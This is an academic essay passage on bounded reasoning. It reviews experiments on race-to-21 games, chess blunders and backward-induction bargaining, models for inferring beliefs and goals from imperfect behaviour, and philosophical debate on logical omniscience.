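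To find out whether the discovery was sudden, Gneezy and colleagues asked another 16 people to think aloud over ten rounds. One solved the game before making a move. The others said as they made their first move that they wanted to see what would happen. Ten of the 16 recognized in the first round that whoever must move from 11 loses. Twelve eventually said the same about 3, some in the first few rounds and some as late as the tenth. Three of the twelve recognized 7 and 3 as losing positions at the same moment. For the rest, the two discoveries usually came several minutes apart, so although a single step could come suddenly, most people did not find the whole solution at once.

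The players seem to have learned most from losing. The 72 silent players spent longer on their moves in lost positions, where no move could help, than in won positions (9.2 seconds against 6.7).

Fifty-two of the 72 players went on to a second game, with moves of up to 4 and a target of 17, where the positions to leave are 2, 7 and 12. A random mover would go wrong three times in four. From the start of this game, the players went wrong only 26% of the time, and they made no mistakes after the sixth round. Someone who had only memorized 3, 7 and 11 from the first game would have done much worse, so most of the players must have learned how to count back from the end.

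### Chess players who race to 100

Skill at one game does not guarantee success at another, even if both reward the same kind of reasoning. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 chess players, including 26 grandmasters, at two American tournaments. Each pair played two races to 100 for $10 each. In one race, players could add from 1 to 9, and a player could force a win by leaving the total at 10, 20, 30 and so on. In the other, they could add from 1 to 10, and the winning totals to leave were 1, 12, 23, 34 and so on up to 89.

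Both races have ten such totals, counting 100, so working backwards takes the same number of steps. Yet in 57% of pairs, one player solved the first race at the first opportunity, leaving 10 and making no mistakes afterwards, while only 13% of pairs solved the second race that early. Nearly two-thirds did not solve the second race until the total reached 78 or more. Grandmasters did somewhat better than other players at the first opportunity, but even they solved the first race only half the time.

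This is a problem for any measure of difficulty that only counts steps. Levitt and his coauthors suggest that players easily notice a pattern like 60, 70, 80, 90, while 56, 67, 78, 89 does not look like a pattern. A player can even lose to someone who follows the second pattern and still not notice it. Players who had already played the race with round numbers solved the other race by 12 nearly 30% of the time, about twice as often as those who had not.

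Among players who had not already solved a race, about three-quarters found the win when it was three plies away, but only 20% to 24% found it at five. Excluding the earlier solvers makes these figures understate what chess players can do. The figures are still surprisingly close to the fictional player's limit, given that many of these people calculate much further ahead in chess.

*How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* describes an experiment by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo in which the number of reasoning steps is a poor measure of difficulty for a different reason. Three players each choose an object. The third player has to match the shape, color or letter of an object on display, the second has to match something about the third player's choice, and the first has to match something about the second's. The third player's role thus takes one step of reasoning, the second's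 takes two, and the first's takes three. Among schoolchildren and university students, Brocas and Carrillo found people who managed only the one-step role and people who managed all three, but no group that managed two steps but not three. Those who managed only the one-step role apparently did not see that they should reason from another player's choice at all.

### Failing to look and failing to combine

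In the race games, players can see everything they need. A player who misses the win at 10 knows the total and the rules but has failed to combine them. In other situations, people miss a conclusion because they never looked at a fact it depends on.

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, studied both kinds of failure in bargaining. Two people took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. It started at about $5 and fell to $2.50 and then $1.25 if they did not agree, and after three rounds they got nothing. Working backwards gives the opening offer of someone who cares only about money:

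1. In the third round, whoever makes the offer can keep nearly all of the $1.25, since the other person gets nothing by refusing.
2. In the second round, the other person must therefore offer about $1.25, and can keep the remaining $1.25.
3. In the first round, an offer of about $1.25 is therefore enough.

People actually offered $2.11 on average. They might have wanted to be fair, expected the other person to refuse an unfair offer, or not worked out that $1.25 was enough. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* reports that offers fell to $1.84 when people bargained with "robots" that they knew would play perfectly, and then to $1.22 after instruction in reasoning backwards. So replacing the human opponent closed about a third of the gap between $2.11 and $1.25, and the instruction closed the rest.

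A computer display recorded which sums the players looked at, in what order and for how long. When players had received no instruction, their pattern of looking did not fit reasoning backwards from the third round.

The two failures matter differently for theories of belief. If a bargainer has never looked at the third sum, then for all she knows it could be $1.25 or $2. Even on the possible-worlds model, she does not believe that offering $1.25 is enough, so her mistake creates no puzzle about omniscience. If she has looked at all three sums, remembers them and knows that she faces a perfect player, then on that model she does believe that $1.25 is enough, even if she goes on to offer $1.84.

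Not knowing how to use information often leads people not to look at it. Someone who doesn't know how the third sum could affect the first offer has no reason to check it, and people searched the numbers better once they learned what to do with them. People may also look at a number and ignore it. Failing to look and failing to use are harder to tell apart in chess, because a player has the whole board in view but may not notice a bishop in the far corner.

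Experiments that do not control for players' concern for fairness and their expectations about other players can make people seem worse at reasoning than they are. Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical omniscience at the laboratory*, controlled for both and found that people could follow longer chains of reasoning than earlier studies of the same game had suggested. But Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, document reasoning failures even among people with strong incentives to succeed, using more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*.

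### Chess moves whose true value is known

Studying missed wins in chess itself requires knowing which positions are won. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases to determine this for positions with at most six pieces. They took about 200 million amateur games from an internet server and a million games between the world's strongest players. They define a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. After excluding lost positions, where no blunder is possible, they had 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 by top players.

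The study compared three predictors of whether a player would blunder: skill, time and difficulty. It measured skill by the player's rating, time by what remained on the clock in games of three minutes a side, and difficulty by features of the position, including the number of legal moves and how many of them were blunders. Difficulty predicted blunders much better than skill or time did. For example, when only one move avoided a blunder, players blundered more often the more legal moves they had.

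So someone trying to predict a mistake can often do better knowing only the position than knowing only the player. But this result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it may seem, because the share of legal moves that are blunders would predict mistakes even among people who moved at random. If 9 of 10 legal moves were blunders, they would blunder 90% of the time. All the amateurs in the comparison also had only three minutes for the whole game, so we can't tell much from the data about what they would have found in an hour.

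In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) examined 106,391 moves from slower games between professionals, in which each player had at least two hours. Tablebases do not cover most of these positions, so they judged the moves with a chess program that is stronger than any human. They also had a weakened version of the program, about as strong as the professionals, choose a move in every position, so that they could study when people do better or worse than a program that searches to a fixed depth.

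The players' moves were as good as the weakened program's 60% of the time. Players with an extra hour on the clock made better moves than the program 3.9 percentage points more often and worse moves 2.5 points less often. In more complex positions, players made both better and worse moves than the program more often, but on average their play was hardly any worse. Skill differences among these professionals mattered little, except that time pressure affected the stronger ones less.

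Players who spent longer on a move also departed from the program's standard more often, and more often for the worse. (The paper's abstract reports the opposite of the first finding, but the paper's estimates are clear.) Players probably think longest about the positions they find hardest, and a program's measure of complexity doesn't fully capture what is hard for a human, so these results are little evidence that thinking makes people play badly.

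Such comparisons cannot identify missed wins as reliably as tablebases do. Anderson and colleagues point out that a program may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result. A program may also rate a position as level when human results favor one side, which is the subject of *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026).

Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated how far people look ahead in a game that is simpler than chess but too complex to solve in one's head. Players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers fitted a model of limited search to people's moves and tested it against their response times and eye movements. Better players looked further ahead. They also remembered positions more accurately, so some of their advantage may come from noticing more of the board.

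### What a wrong move leaves open

In the first round of the race to 15, the 72 players got the first move wrong 59% of the time, compared with 67% for random moves. We would expect this result if about one in nine players had found the answer and the rest guessed, or if nobody had found it and many had mistaken ideas that happened to favor the right move slightly.

A player who adds 1 at 10 in the game of 21 may believe that this is the better move, may have no view and be playing to see what happens, or may be following a hunch that she would not bet on. Some of the people who thought aloud moved just to see what would happen and had no view about which move was best. Others overlooked replies that would hurt them and expected the opponent to make the move that would let them win. Reasoning like this can lead a player to believe that a losing move wins. The people who thought aloud made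 about as many mistakes as those who played in silence, so an observer with only a record of the moves might not have been able to tell players with no view from players with a false belief.

A move that looks wrong also need not involve a mistake in reasoning. The professionals in the study by Zegners and colleagues were more likely to play worse than the weakened program when they were already ahead, perhaps because they chose safe, simple moves over stronger but riskier ones. Levitt and colleagues found a clearer case when their chess players also played the "centipede game", in which two people take turns to stop or pass, and the money at stake doubles with each pass. Someone who reasons backwards and expects the other player to do the same will stop at once and take $4. Of the fifteen people who had played both races to 100 without a mistake, ten moved first in the centipede game, and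 all ten passed. This was sensible, since players who passed on the first move earned about $45 on average. One grandmaster explained that he passed because his opponent was a friend he could trust.

Correct moves can also mislead an observer because, as Gneezy and colleagues note, a player may make them by chance or for the wrong reason. In the race to 100 where players add from 1 to 9, someone who likes round numbers could bring the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and win without believing that any of the earlier totals was a winning one.

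## Can an observer tell a false belief from reasoning that stopped too soon?

Suppose someone watches a stranger play the game of 21. The total is 16, and the stranger adds 1, although adding 2 would let her force a win. She may not have looked far enough ahead to see any difference between her moves, she may have a false belief about the rules, or she may not be trying to win. The observer cannot tell which from one move, but he can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much the move should change the probability he gives each explanation.

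### Three explanations of one move

He starts with a prior probability for each explanation, which is how likely he thought it was before he saw the move. He multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability that she would add 1 if that explanation were true. Then he divides the products by their sum, 0.55, to get posterior probabilities that add up to 1.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
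|---|---|---|---|---|
| She looks one ply ahead and picks at random | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| She thinks the target is 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| She wants to lose | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

One move takes the total to 18 at most, so a player who looks no further has no reason to prefer either move. If the target were 20, adding 1 would be the right move because it leaves 17. A player who wants to lose also adds 1, because adding 2 would leave 18 and put her in a winning position.

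The move nearly doubles the probability of each unusual explanation, but it is still much more likely that she stopped thinking too soon. That conclusion depends heavily on the priors. If the observer knew that she had just come from a table where the target was 20, he might start with 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 instead. The posteriors would then be 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07, and a false belief would be the best explanation. The likelihoods are also correct only if a player with the wrong target or the wish to lose thinks far enough ahead to find the move that suits her. If she too looked only one ply ahead, she would pick a move at random, whatever she believed or wanted, and the observer would learn nothing from it.

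A move at 19 is far more informative. A player who looks one ply ahead sees that adding 2 reaches 21, and does it. A player who thinks the target is 20 adds 1 and expects to have won, and a player who wants to lose also adds 1. So if she adds 1, the observer can almost rule out short look-ahead, though not completely, because people slip. If players make an unintended move 5% of the time, the posteriors after she adds 1 at both 16 and 19 are about 0.20 for short look-ahead and 0.40 for each of the others.

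It is harder to tell from her moves whether she has the wrong target or wants to lose. At 10, 13, 16 and 19 she would add 1 in either case, so moves from these totals can't distinguish the two, however many we see. At 18, a player who thinks the target is 20 adds 2, while one who wants to lose has no reason to prefer either move, so adding 2 is only twice as likely if she has the wrong target. Asking her which total wins is much quicker. She will say 20 if she has the wrong target and 21 if she is losing on purpose, unless she also wants to hide what she is doing.

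### Why behavior alone fits too many explanations

The observer considered only three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what he could infer if he allowed every combination of a goal and a way of reasoning. They represent a person's goal by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p is whatever turns goals into behavior, including all the person's biases and limits. A policy π specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a goal together explain the policy if

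p(R) = π.

Even an observer who already knows the whole policy, and so would gain nothing by watching for longer, can't work out the goal. For any goal and any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that goal, namely one that produces the policy whatever the goal is.

Take a player who finds the win from 19 and 16 but always adds 1 at 13. Each of these explanations fits everything she does:

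- She wants to win, looks three plies ahead, and adds 1 when she sees no difference.
- She wants to lose, but reasons so perversely that she always picks the move that looks best for winning.
- She wants only to make the very moves she makes, and is perfectly good at getting what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and moves out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't show which explanation is right, although most people would use it to dismiss all but the first as contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Any explanation that fits the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so the explanation can't be much simpler than the policy. The explanation by habit consists of the policy and very little else, so it is one of the simplest possible. Turning a player who wants to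 win into a perverse player who wants to lose takes only two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one in front of the planner.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages in which simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a goal, take little code. They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation of human behavior that people would accept is more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

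They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The observer of the game of 21 relied on several, including a prior of only 0.05 that the player wanted to lose and a prior of zero that she was a perverse reasoner. Asking the player for the target doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behavior, and it is evidence of what she believes only if people usually say what they think.

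An observer can still infer beliefs and goals despite this result, but the inference is only as reliable as its assumptions. Dennett's method, for example, assumes that people believe what they ought to believe. This assumption is enough to select one explanation, but it often selects the wrong one when a player misses a win.

### Estimating how long someone thinks

Psychologists and computer scientists often assume that the better an action is, the more likely people are to choose it. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is its value and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare.

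Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the Boltzmann model accounts for how good an action is but not for how hard that is to work out. In the game of 21, a winning move is worth the same at a total of 13 as at 19, and so is a losing move, so the model predicts equally frequent mistakes at both totals. If a player always finds the winning move at 19, guesses at 13, and faces the two totals equally often, the best-fitting Boltzmann model predicts that she will be right 75% of the time at each.

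Jacob and colleagues instead assume that a person runs a search and stops when a budget runs out. The observer does not know the budget, so he considers every possible one and weights it by its probability:

P(move) = Σ P(budget) × P(move given that budget).

Suppose the observer thinks that a player is equally likely to look one, three or five plies ahead. He sees her win from 16 but go wrong at 13. With one ply, she would have guessed both times, so this record would have probability 0.25. With three plies, she would have been sure to find the move at 16 and guessed at 13, which gives 0.5. With five plies, she would have found both moves, so he can rule out this depth. The posteriors are one third for one ply and two thirds for three, so he should expect her to find the win at 16 next time with probability five in six.

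Repeating the search for each budget could take the observer a long time. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using search methods that can stop at any step and give their best answer so far. A search that runs to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones, so the observer needs to run it only once.

They tested the approach on three tasks. In the simplest, five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits of different value. The method recovered each agent's search depth almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the agents reasoned as the method assumes, so this only shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

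The other two tasks used records of real people. In one, a speaker described a color so that a listener could pick it out from three. The best speakers seemed to consider how a listener would interpret their words, while the weakest could be modeled as just naming the color. In the other task, chess, the method inferred larger budgets for higher-rated players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games with more time. We would expect these results if the budgets measure how much people think.

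The method hardly improved predictions of what people did, though. It predicted 44.17% of chess moves when it grouped players by rating, compared with 43.77% for a rival that varied how far players trusted their search over their first instinct, and 42.06% for a model with no search. With the color descriptions, the method was sometimes slightly worse than a Boltzmann model. Records of moves are therefore not strong evidence that players differ in their budgets rather than in some other way, even if budgets are easier to interpret.

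### Recognizing a goal from a failed plan

An observer who expects perfect planning will mistake some planning failures for evidence about what someone wants. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a puzzle in which a character walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one case, two doors block the way to the blue gem, and the character uses its only key on the first door when it should have collected two more keys first. After that, it can never reach the gem. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the character did not want the blue gem, because a perfect planner who wanted it would not have wasted the key. A person watching thinks that the character wanted the gem but failed to plan ahead.

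Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote a program that can draw the same conclusion. It assumes that the character searches for a while, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The program works as follows:

1. Start with many guesses, each of which specifies a goal.
2. For each guess, run a short search toward that goal to get a partial plan.
3. Compare each new move with these plans, and give more weight to the guesses that predicted it.
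4. When a plan runs out or the character departs from it, search again from the present position. From time to time, replace guesses that have little weight.

The program never has to find the perfect route to any gem. This matters because an observer may plan no better than the person he is watching.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such episodes and said which gem they thought the character wanted. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the program's, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.51 with those of a program that assumed Boltzmann choices. The sample was very small, but *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) followed up with larger groups and a richer model. This model allows a person to have the goal slightly wrong, stop planning too soon, or do something she did not intend. In the paper's example, someone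 who steps out of the house and turns straight back for her keys has probably made a slip. If she walks to the bus stop before turning around, it is more likely that she didn't think ahead.

Eighteen people judged the gem puzzle, and their answers correlated with the model's at 0.87. In one episode, they recognized that the character wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door on the way to that gem, even though it had just made the gem impossible to reach. The Boltzmann model shifted its guess toward the yellow gem, because that was the only one the character could still get without a key.

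Another 27 people watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", they concluded it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely, because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.86. Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of episode, such as those where the character merely slipped, so these results support the general idea more strongly than they support each part of the model.

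Alanqary and colleagues also asked people directly whether the character had made a mistake. When it had, 81% noticed in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word puzzle. But in the word puzzle, people identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. They could often tell what the character wanted without being able to say what had gone wrong.

### When a false belief explains the same behavior

In the gem puzzle, the observer and the character have the same beliefs about the maze. Neither Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nor Alanqary and colleagues let the character believe, for example, that one key opens two doors. A character with that false belief might plan perfectly and still waste its key. An observer who doesn't consider false beliefs will attribute the failure to poor planning, even if little evidence supports that explanation.

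Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do include false beliefs, together with a weakness for temptation. In their main example, Alice sets off by the shortest route toward a vegetarian café. The route passes a donut store, and she goes in. This is an odd thing to do whatever she wanted, because there was another branch of the donut store nearer to where she started. There are at least three explanations:

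- She wanted the café, and didn't foresee that she would give in when the donuts were close.
- She wanted donuts, and didn't know that the nearer branch was open.
- She wanted donuts, and likes the branch she went to better.

Evans and colleagues model temptation by assuming that people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and that the first bit of delay matters most. Such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Only some people foresee this about themselves. Beth has the same tastes as Alice but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donuts.

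The model assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs and self-knowledge. Evans and colleagues compared its conclusions with those of people who saw the same maps. When people learned that the walker knew all about the restaurants and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When they learned neither, most explained the walk by a false belief or a preference. One person wrote that the walker must have been heading for a noodle shop, found it closed, and settled for the café. The model also gave these explanations a higher probability than temptation, because Alice's walk fits temptation only if she likes the café slightly more than the donuts.

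In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the café once, and 54% of them concluded that she preferred the café. The model's probability for that preference was 0.59. Both figures are close to even, so they don't show that observers can reliably infer a preference from behavior that goes against it. But people clearly did not just count choices, since most would then have concluded that she preferred the donut store.

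The walkers in this model can be ignorant or weak-willed, but they never run out of time to think. The observer at the game of 21 needs a model that allows for both false beliefs and short look-ahead, because he has to compare the two. With three explanations, he can do this on paper. With more, he soon faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because each new kind of error gives him another way to fit the same moves. In a game he can at least choose which totals she faces, and a move at 19 separates explanations that a hundred moves at 16 might not.

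### Observers with limits of their own

An observer also has limited time and memory. Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, study a formal model of reasoners who attribute beliefs and rules of inference to each other. They show that if the reasoners have limited memory and computing power, their attributions are not guaranteed to be correct, even if they go on reasoning forever.

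Unlimited time doesn't help. For example, a player may have two chains of reasoning to follow but room in her memory for only a few conclusions, so she has to forget an old one to add a new one. Even if an observer knows everything she started with and every rule she uses, he can't tell which conclusions she holds now if he doesn't know which chain she is working on. While he waits, she may keep replacing old conclusions with new ones, so his guess may not get any better.

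Alechina and Logan solve this by having the observer also attribute a reasoning strategy, in the form of preferences about which sentences to derive. They show that a bounded reasoner who knows another's strategy makes attributions that are correct in the limit. In the example of the two chains, an observer who knew that the player always works on the left-hand board first could follow her reasoning in the same order.

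This condition is hard to meet when the reasoner is a person. A chess player's strategy includes which moves she looks at first and when she gives up on a line, and she probably couldn't describe it herself. But an observer doesn't need to know all of it. In the game of 21, knowing that a player works forward from the present total and stops after three plies is enough to predict most of her mistakes.

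### Crediting people with facts they never learned

Studies often find that people attribute their own knowledge to others too freely. In *Naïve epistemics*, published in *Cognition*, Bio and Khemlani asked people what follows from short descriptions of a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked and nobody can get in. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is a globe in the library.

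It follows that the password is "pear", but not that Taylor knows this, because nobody has told Taylor about the globe. Bio and Khemlani call it an omniscience error to answer that Taylor knows or believes the password is "pear". In their first five experiments, people built an answer by clicking on phrases such as "Taylor", "knows that" and "the password is pear", or clicked "nothing follows". In half the problems of the first three experiments, the person in the story was in the same room as the object and could presumably see it, so the table also gives the results for problems in which the person had no access to it.

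| Experiment | People | What was new | Errors overall | Errors when the person had no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 54 | The basic version | 44% | 33% |
| 1b | 43 | The story used other verbs than the answers | 50% | 46% |
| 1c | 43 | "You discover that" there is a globe | 39% | 34% |
| 1d | 45 | You know about the globe and Taylor does not | 27% | 27% |
| 1e | 55 | Also asked what you, or what Taylor, can conclude | 17% | 17% |

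The right-hand column is the better guide. If Taylor is standing in the library, it is reasonable to suppose that Taylor has seen the globe, though Bio and Khemlani count this as an error too. In the last two experiments, the story said outright that the person did not know about the object, and some participants still credited that person with the conclusion. In the last experiment, they did so 21% of the time when asked what the person in the story could conclude, and 13% of the time when asked what they themselves could conclude.

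The phrases on the screen may have encouraged some of these errors, since a participant who sees a button marked "knows that" may feel she ought to use it. In a further experiment, 55 people typed their answers freely, and the error rate fell to 13%. This test was the most natural, and it suggests that the error is real but much less common than the first experiments imply. Bio and Khemlani say that such errors may be very rare in everyday life.

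They explain the error by how people keep track of what others think. On their theory, people imagine a situation, such as one with a globe in the library and "pear" as the password, and mentally tag it with the person whose thought it is. When people then learn that there really is a globe, they should build a separate picture of the facts. That takes effort, so they often add the globe to the picture already tagged as Taylor's, and Taylor then seems to know about it.

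People show a similar confusion when they reason about what one person believes another believes. In another experiment, 36 people read, for instance, that Amari believes that Riley believes that an animal is a buzzard. When asked whether it followed that Amari believes it is a buzzard, 69% said yes. It doesn't follow, since Amari may think that Riley is wrong.

### Crediting people with conclusions they have not drawn

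The omniscience error differs from the mistake of thinking that the player at 10 believes that adding 2 wins. Taylor lacks a fact, whereas the player has all the facts but hasn't put them together. Suppose the player's friend also knows the rules but is in the next room and can't see the total. An observer who says that the friend knows that adding 2 wins has lost track of who has seen what. Saying this about the player doesn't involve that mistake, but it overestimates how far she can reason. Like the bargainer who never looked at the third sum, the friend lacks the answer even on the possible-worlds model.

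Bio and Khemlani's fourth experiment is closer to the player's case. Forty-five people read, for example, that Sammy knows that if it's July, then the thing moving near the trees is a fox, and that Sammy knows it's July. In 77% of answers to such problems, people concluded that Sammy knows it's a fox. Only 10% of answers were simply that it's a fox, though this follows just as well. When Sammy believed, but didn't know, one of the two premises, people usually answered that he believes it's a fox.

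These answers are reasonable, since Sammy has to take only one easy step, which almost any adult would take. To explain them, Bio and Khemlani propose that when people can draw a conclusion from what someone else thinks, they attribute it to that person by default. If so, what observers attribute will depend on how well they themselves reason. Only observers who have worked out that adding 2 wins at 10 will tend to assume that the player knows it too.

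The experiment with typed answers provides some evidence of this. Half the problems needed modus ponens and half needed modus tollens, which most people find harder. People made omniscience errors in 22% of the easy problems and 5% of the hard ones. One reason may be that they more often failed to draw the hard conclusion themselves, and so had nothing to attribute. This evidence is weak, since the harder inference did not reduce errors in every experiment. No problem took more than one step, so the experiments also don't show whether people would credit Sammy with a conclusion ten steps away.

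Psychologists call a related bias the curse of knowledge. Bio and Khemlani cite papers from 2004 and 2007 in which Susan Birch and Paul Bloom report that knowing how an event turned out makes it harder to reason about the beliefs of people who don't know. A chess commentator who has seen a computer's analysis is in a similar position. He knows the winning move and has to judge whether a player with two minutes left should have seen it. He may do better if he first looks at the board for two minutes without the analysis.

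### Keeping track of what others know

Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) suggest in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* that our way of thinking about other minds may be a good compromise, even if people are prone to such errors. Psychologists use "mindreading" for the ordinary ability to work out what others think and want. A state of mind is factive if a person can have it only about something true. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that the target is 20 when it is 21, but belief is not.

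A full model of another person's mind would contain everything she believes, true or false, and building one takes a lot of memory and computation. In a 2025 version of the paper, Quillien and Taylor-Davies argue that people can often use less of both by tracking which facts in their own picture of the world the other person also knows. They use a simple formal model to look for strategies that predict behavior well with limited computing capacity.

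*Factive theory of mind* (2021) argues that psychologists concentrate too much on whether people can represent false beliefs. It proposes that what matters is tracking how someone else understands the world and keeping this separate from one's own understanding. An observer can do that by noting what the other person doesn't know, without attributing any false belief to her.

The factive approach would also explain why people find it easier to attribute knowledge than belief, since a belief may not match anything in the observer's own picture of the world. Bio and Khemlani's results only partly fit this explanation. People made more omniscience errors with "believes" than with "knows" in two of their experiments, but there was no reliable difference in the others. In *Desire, Decoupling, and Factive Mentalizing*, Akshan deAlwis objects that the explanation doesn't carry over to desire. People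 often want things to be different from how they are, yet desires are quick and easy to attribute, and children learn to attribute them early. He therefore proposes a different account of why knowledge is easier to attribute.

A list of truths with ticks represents some players of the game of 21 much better than others. If a player stops reasoning too soon when the total is 10, the observer can simply leave "adding 2 wins" unticked. He can't tell from the missing tick whether she lacks a fact or has failed to work something out, but he will rightly not count on her to find the move. If a player thinks the target is 20, the observer can leave "the target is 21" unticked, but he can't tick "the target is 20", because it is false and so isn't on his list. He will therefore expect her to play without a plan, but she will confidently bring the total to 17, and he won't understand why she looks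 pleased when she gets to 20.

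## What should someone believe before working out the answer?

When the total is 10, the player who looks three plies ahead can't see the end of the game and has no view about which move wins. The answer follows from the rules and the total, and she knows both. Philosophers disagree about whether having no view makes her less than fully rational.

### Commitment, obligation and blame

A person's commitments can differ from what she ought to believe now, and both can differ from what others may blame her for missing. Jago's novice misses a win that is too deep for her to find. She is committed to there being a win, but if she believed it now she would be guessing, and nobody would blame her for missing it.

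Jago does blame the player who thinks that a queen can move only one square. When this player leaves his rook in the path of a distant queen, he may be reasoning well from what he accepts, which even commits him to the rook being safe. He ought to give up the false rule. Blaming him seems right if someone explained the rules and he didn't listen. If his teacher got them wrong, the teacher deserves the blame, though the move is just as bad.

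A person who discovers a commitment need not start believing it. If someone shows a player that her beliefs imply something she rejects, Jago expects her either to accept it or to give up one of those beliefs. Sometimes it is reasonable to do neither. In the preface paradox, an author believes each of the 300 claims in her book but also believes that at least one is false, because she knows that she makes mistakes. If each claim has a 0.99 chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 are true is only about 0.05. Skovgaard-Olsen (2017), in *The problem of logical omniscience, the preface paradox, and doxastic commitments*, approaches such cases using the philosopher Robert Brandom's distinction between the commitments a person acknowledges and those that follow from them.

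People can also fail to believe what they ought to without being to blame. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. They can't help believing it, but the belief is still irrational. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, concludes that rationality can require people to do things they can't. He distinguishes two senses of "ought". A chef ought, in the "thin" sense, to make delicious food even if he is a hopeless cook. The "thick" sense applies only to what people can do, and others may hold them responsible for it. Smithies thinks everyone ought, in the thin sense, to be certain of every logical truth.

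### From easy steps to omniscience

Smithies takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but has no idea where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly.

*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) shows that if rationality requires people to draw every simple consequence of what they believe, then only a logically omniscient person is perfectly rational. First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", can be set up so that every rule is simple and a series of steps leads from any premises to each of their first-order consequences. So anyone who believes some premises but doesn't believe something that follows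 from them has failed to take a simple step somewhere. Bjerring used much the same chain of steps to show that certain models cannot describe a moderately rational person, but Dogramaci uses it to support a claim about what people ought to believe.

The philosopher Richard Foley objected that if knowing all of logic is an ideal, so is knowing every fact about the world, and nobody thinks rationality requires that. Smithies answers by imagining a demon that deceives people. If the demon makes someone see things that aren't there, her false beliefs may still be perfectly rational, but if it makes contradictions seem true to her, it has damaged her rationality. Smithies explains the difference by saying that experience justifies beliefs about our surroundings, whereas a logical truth by itself justifies believing it. On this view, everyone has justification for believing every logical truth,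 even before anyone has proved it. Finding a proof only enables a person to use that justification. Someone who guesses correctly also has it but doesn't use it.

The demon's victim, however, gets elementary logic wrong. Her case supports requiring people to avoid obvious contradictions and accept simple rules, but it gives much less support to requiring certainty about a theorem whose proof fills a book.

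### Limited capacity and better things to do

The most obvious reply, that nobody can be logically omniscient, works only against the thick sense of "ought". Smithies can accept that nobody meets the standard and that nobody is to blame for it. Even a computer program can't decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. But Smithies goes too far in saying that no algorithm could generate all the logical truths, since a program can list them one after another forever.

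Dogramaci distinguishes two senses of "ideal". In the first, a theorist of reasoning idealizes by ignoring limits of time and memory, as physicists ignore friction. This simplifies the theory but gives no reason to accept what it implies about people. In the second, an ideally rational person always follows every norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person could not be slow or forgetful, since "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. He admits that he has no argument for this beyond our understanding of the concept. He also denies that anyone ought to carry out every possible calculation, just as nobody ought to count the jellybeans in every jar.

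Kelly's mistake still needs an explanation. Building on Harman's advice to avoid cluttering the mind, Dogramaci proposes that people must believe a consequence of what they know only if they are or ought to be interested in it, and only if it is simple or they recognize that it follows. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, whereas most people have no reason to be interested in most theorems.

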